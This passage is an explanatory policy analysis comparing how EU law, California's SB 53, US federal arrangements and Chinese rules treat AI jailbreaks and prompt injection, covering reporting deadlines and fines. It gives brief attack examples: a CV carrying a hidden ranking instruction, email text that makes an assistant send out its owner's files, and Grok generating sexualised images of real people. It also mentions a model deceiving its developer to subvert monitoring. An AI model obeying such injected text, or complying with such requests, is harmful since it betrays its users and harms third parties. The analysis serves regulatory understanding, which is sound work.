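The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, education, policing and critical infrastructure. Article 15 requires these systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Robustness covers "errors, faults or inconsistencies", including those that arise when people interact with the system. Cybersecurity covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's outputs by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The article's examples of AI-specific vulnerabilities include "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

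Suppose an employer uses a model to rank job applicants, and one applicant hides an instruction in their CV telling the model to rank them first. The applicant is an unauthorised third party, so this is a cybersecurity problem. If a recruiter jailbreaks the model to sort candidates by religion, the cybersecurity label fits less well, because the recruiter is allowed to use the system. If the model sorts them by religion when the recruiter simply asks, it looks more like a robustness failure. Article 15 therefore separates cases in much the same way as the boundary test.

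None of this applies yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that a July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. Once the rules apply, breaches of Article 15 can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to myctrl.tools' *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*.

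An ordinary chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system under the EU AI Act, so a weapons jailbreak is more likely to fall under the act's rules for general-purpose models. The strictest of these rules cover the few most advanced models, which the act describes as posing "systemic risk". Recital 115, in the act's explanatory preamble, lists "circumvention of safety measures" alongside model theft as something cybersecurity protection should consider, which suggests that a jailbreak is a security matter.

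The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* treats the circumvention of safety measures as a safety matter, whereas the recital lists it under cybersecurity. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the act, though following it isn't conclusive proof. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) puts jailbreaking under "safety mitigations", which must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". Examples include filters and training a model to refuse. "Security mitigations" deal with unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and theft of the model.

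Under the code, a developer is exempt from the security commitment if its model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, since a thief would gain little by stealing a model worse than a free one. But if the commitment also covered jailbreaks, the developer could stop defending its model against them. The code instead treats jailbreak resistance as safety, so a better free model doesn't automatically excuse a developer from defending its own against jailbreaks.

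The Fable 5 dispute was hard to settle because nobody had written down exactly what the model should refuse. The code also addresses this problem by requiring developers to give the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, a report that lists the topics on which a model should refuse instructions and explains how it should rank conflicting principles. The office can then compare a model's behaviour with its developer's stated intentions. A list of topics may still be too coarse to settle whether "fix this code" was allowed.

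The code gives some outside testers better terms than the companies' bug bounties do. Developers promise not to retaliate against independent external evaluators who meet certain conditions, such as not misusing user data. Developers also may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days, unless publishing would materially increase the risk or there is a similarly exceptional reason. Samwald and colleagues call the procedure that evaluators must follow "responsible vulnerability disclosure", a term borrowed from security, although much of what these evaluators test comes under safety.

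### When Europe's AI Office has to be told

Under the code, a developer must report when its model's involvement leads to certain kinds of harm. After learning of that involvement, the developer has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to someone's health, property or fundamental rights, or to the environment. A reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to require a report.

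If a man tricks a chatbot into explaining how to make a poisonous gas and uses it to harm his neighbour, the developer has 15 days to report a serious injury or ten days to report a death. These deadlines are the same whether or not he used a trick. The trick becomes relevant later, when the developer must explain the root cause, including the inputs used and "any failures or circumventions" of its safeguards.

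If a researcher finds the same jailbreak and nobody is hurt, none of these deadlines applies, but the developer may still have to act. Before release, it must justify its view that the model's risks are acceptable, with a margin that allows for people getting around the safeguards. A universal jailbreak for chemical weapons could undermine that justification, and the developer would then have to update its report to the AI Office within "a reasonable amount of time" under the code. The developer initially decides whether the jailbreak is serious enough to require an update.

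If the risk is no longer acceptable, the developer must take appropriate measures, which may include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, including by ordering recalls. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

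### Does the Cyber Resilience Act reach a jailbreak?

Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, has a much shorter deadline. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to report any "actively exploited vulnerability" in a product with digital elements, which means most connected devices and software. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must submit an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix is available. Manufacturers that don't comply can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm CMS.

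A chatbot may not be a product under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarizes the Commission's July guidance, under which software usually falls outside the law when it runs remotely and users only access it. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, cites the guidance's example of an app, which is a product if someone installs it on a phone but generally isn't if people use it only in a browser. But when an installed app can't work without a remote service that its manufacturer developed, the service counts as part of the product. The law would therefore seem to cover the servers behind a developer's own chatbot app, though a developer that offered the same model only through a website would probably not have to file a report.

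The European Union's *Article 3 Definitions* (2024) describes a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, which is broader than many definitions in security glossaries. It takes the meaning of "cyber threat" from the EU's 2019 Cybersecurity Act, which covers anything that could damage or adversely affect network and information systems, their users "and other persons". Supporters of the security label therefore have a decent argument that a weapons jailbreak qualifies, since its victims would be among those other persons. However, the legislators who wrote the 2019 law were very unlikely to have had in mind a chatbot that explains nerve agents.

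The hardest condition to meet is active exploitation, which requires reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" exploited the weakness in a system "without permission of the system owner". Barton-Cooper's report to xAI wouldn't have met it, because a researcher who tells the company isn't malicious. Boko Haram's use of jailbreaks might meet it, but such a user has an account, which raises the same dispute as in American hacking law over what counts as permission. Someone who jailbreaks a model running on their own computer is presumably the system owner and needs nobody's permission.

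Prompt injection fits these criteria much better. When hidden text in an email makes an installed assistant send out its owner's files, a malicious actor has exploited a flaw without the permission of anyone who owns the system. CMS cites this kind of attack as an example of the risks of adding AI to a product. NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, notes that the law never mentions prompt injection but argues that the law's requirements "clearly imply" controls against it.

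The law also includes a duty to report severe incidents, but this doesn't help much with jailbreaks, because the duty concerns a product's ability to protect the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of "data or functions". It seems strained to argue that refusing is a function and that a jailbreak damages its integrity, since the model refuses the next person exactly as before.

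So a weapons jailbreak probably doesn't trigger the 24-hour notification deadline, though a regulator could read the text otherwise. The July guidance isn't binding, and Orrick notes that the Commission may issue more on how this law and the AI Act fit together. Until then, a cautious company might report a jailbreak that criminals are using, since an unnecessary notification costs far less than the maximum fine.

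CMS considers a business that integrates a model into a product and sells that product under its own name to be the product's manufacturer. It thinks it makes little legal difference whether the model is downloaded or accessed over the internet. But the law's recitals exclude cloud services designed and developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility. A pharmacy whose health app calls another company's model would clearly be responsible for the app, but it is less clear that the pharmacy would have to report a weakness in the hosted model.

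### California's threshold

California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
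- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A jailbreak alone is none of these. The first is an ordinary security breach labeled as a safety issue, and the last involves a model deceiving its developer, whereas in a jailbreak a user deceives the model. The remaining category is catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded its developer's or user's control, or carried out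 a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

The man who gasses one neighbour would therefore not cause a reportable incident, even if the developer knew which jailbreak he had used. A criminal who jailbreaks a model and personally directs it through an attack on a hospital network apparently would not cause one either, however costly the damage, because the law's cyberattack provision applies only when no human is meaningfully supervising the model.

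SB 53 has its own test of uplift. A risk doesn't count if it comes from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore point to a textbook but, unlike on Anthropic's severity scale, not to another company's chatbot. This prevents two companies from each using the other's failure to excuse their own.

The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also submit reports, but the state has to review only those from developers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. CalMatters (2025) notes that individual reports are closed to public records requests, but the state will publish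 summaries from 2027.

Another part of SB 53, which may apply to jailbreaks more often, bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. A company that told the public its weapons safeguards were working, when it had not answered a report of a universal jailbreak, might have to defend that statement even if nobody had been hurt.

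### Washington's voluntary arrangements

The main federal document is an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It created the vulnerability clearinghouse that Anthropic later agreed to join. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the clearinghouse to coordinate scanning for "software vulnerabilities", confirm them, and organise repairs and the distribution of patches. It doesn't mention jailbreaks. The order addresses flaws that AI can find in other software, such as a hospital's database, rather than flaws in the AI itself.

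The order also sets up a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides which ones are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". The designation depends on what a model can do, whether or not it refuses to do it. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

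The order directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Someone who jailbreaks a model to break into a bank's network would face prosecution for the break-in, and prosecutors wouldn't need to show that the jailbreak itself was hacking.

Ten days after the order, the government imposed the export controls on Fable 5, bypassing a voluntary system that had barely begun. When the controls ended, Anthropic published a list of commitments that address jailbreaks much more directly than the order does. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, the company will give officials early access to both the model and its safeguards so they can attack both before release. After a significant jailbreak, it will quickly investigate, notify officials and share the new safeguards for independent testing. It will also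 set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and show officials its reports on misuse before publishing them.

The commitments include no deadline or penalty, and Anthropic doesn't define "significant", though it could use its severity scale to do so. They also bind only Anthropic. The company wants "strong regulation" that applies equally to all frontier developers, and it has an obvious commercial reason to want its rivals under the same obligations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce and notes that the possibility of another shutdown was a risk to the company's plans to sell shares to the public. Because Anthropic made the commitments under that pressure, they are voluntary only in a limited sense.

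Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told Congress that many other developers already share information voluntarily with CAISI, and argued for strengthening these arrangements instead of building new ones. Meserole also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may tell one another under antitrust and export-control law. That request looks more urgent after June, because a developer might reasonably wonder whether describing a jailbreak of a controlled model to a foreign colleague could need a licence.

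### Grok and the people in the photographs

Regulators treated the best-known case of unwanted images as a failure of duty. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began replying to photographs of real people, mostly women, asking xAI's chatbot Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis. Grok posted many of the results publicly, and some appeared to show children.

Most of these users didn't need to trick Grok. xAI's usage policy banned pornographic depictions of real people, but that rule applies to customers. If xAI also meant Grok to refuse, the model was complying with plain requests it should have refused, on an enormous scale. If xAI had given Grok no such rule, or one that allowed bikinis, the policy was at fault and the model was working as designed.

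Regulators did not need to decide whether Grok's compliance was a security flaw or a policy failure before acting. On 12 January 2026 Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into whether X had met its duties under the Online Safety Act, including assessing the risk of illegal content and taking it down quickly. California's attorney general began investigating xAI two days later, and on 16 January demanded that it stop producing the images. On 26 January the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, over whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok's features.

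In the middle of that month, X announced that it had stopped Grok's account on the platform from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The investigations didn't depend on a technical fix, because under these laws a company can fail in its duty the day it launches a feature if it hasn't seriously considered what people would do with it. Opening a case is not a finding that anyone broke the law, but if the regulators do find a breach, Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and the Commission up to 6% of turnover.

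The security label would have added little here, because nobody had broken into an account or stolen a file, and many of the photographs were already public. Each picture still had an identifiable victim who had never asked Grok for anything.

The EU's July amendment to the AI Act bans AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, the bans apply from 2 December 2026. The act reserves its largest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, for prohibited practices like these.

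The ban easily covers an app sold for undressing people. It is less clear how it treats a general image editor whose filters somebody has jailbroken. White & Case advises any business whose system can produce such content to review its technical safeguards and terms of use, which suggests that weak safeguards could create legal risk for a company. If so, a regulator will have to decide how strong a filter must be before only the person who bypasses it is to blame, much as a court does in a product liability case.

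### One word in Chinese

Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so Chinese officials can regulate unwanted compliance without choosing between the labels. The country's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a cybersecurity standards committee published in 2024 and revised in 2025, divides risks into those that come from the technology and those that come from its use. It puts adversarial attacks on models in the first group and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in the second. Jailbreaking a model to get help with such weapons involves both kinds of risk.

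Under the same committee's *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), a service should refuse at least 95% of a set of test questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it ought to answer. The 5% limit restricts how far a developer can err toward refusal, which none of the Western rules above does as directly. Meeting the 95% threshold is little evidence of resistance to jailbreaks, because a model could meet it easily and still have a universal jailbreak.

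China's 2023 rules for public generative AI services impose the broadest reporting duty discussed here. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the problem by measures such as retraining the model, and report to the authorities. These requirements apply whether or not anyone was hurt or the user tricked the model.

The content China forbids chatbots to produce includes incitement to subvert state power, so a chatbot that answers a banned political question has an *anquan* (safety or security) failure, just as one that explains a nerve agent does. This sounds like what critics of Western reporting want when they ask for security teams to handle every breach of a content rule. But once every breach counts as a security failure, whoever writes the content rules also decides what counts as a threat to security.

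### What each treatment triggers

The table compares what would require a company to report, the deadline for reporting, and the maximum financial penalty for breaking the rules.

| Rule | Label | What starts a report | Deadline | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code for general-purpose models | Safety | Serious harm, death, a major breach or infrastructure failure | 2 to 15 days | €15 million or 3% of turnover, under the AI Act |
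| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Security | A malicious actor exploits a vulnerability | 24 hours | €15 million or 2.5% of turnover |
| California's SB 53 | Safety | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | $1 million per violation |
| Anthropic's US commitments | Security | A significant jailbreak | "Quickly" | None stated |
| EU ban on sexual images without consent | Prohibited practice | No report needed for a breach | None | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
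| China's generative AI rules | *Anquan* | The provider discovers illegal content | Promptly | Depends on the law broken |

Classifying a flaw as a security issue brings the shortest fixed reporting deadline that doesn't depend on somebody being in danger, which is Europe's 24 hours. A short deadline makes sense for software because criminals exploiting a flaw in one company's product may soon use it against thousands of others. A universal jailbreak that works on several companies' models poses the same risk, but Europe's rule probably doesn't cover it. A developer could also learn that a terrorist group was using such a jailbreak for weapons advice, block it before anybody was hurt, and not have to report it to California.

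The largest fines are for failing to protect people from foreseeable harm or for offering something the law forbids, rather than for problems classified as security issues. An investigation like the one into Grok would therefore pose a greater financial risk to a company than reporting a vulnerability late.

Whether a model is withdrawn from the market depends even less on the label. The Commission can order a withdrawal when a model's risks are unacceptable, but SB 53 gives California no such power. In the one case where a reported jailbreak led to the public losing access to a leading model, the US government used export controls, which govern who may receive a technology. Officials didn't have to show that the jailbreak met any legal definition of a vulnerability or that Anthropic had broken a safety rule.
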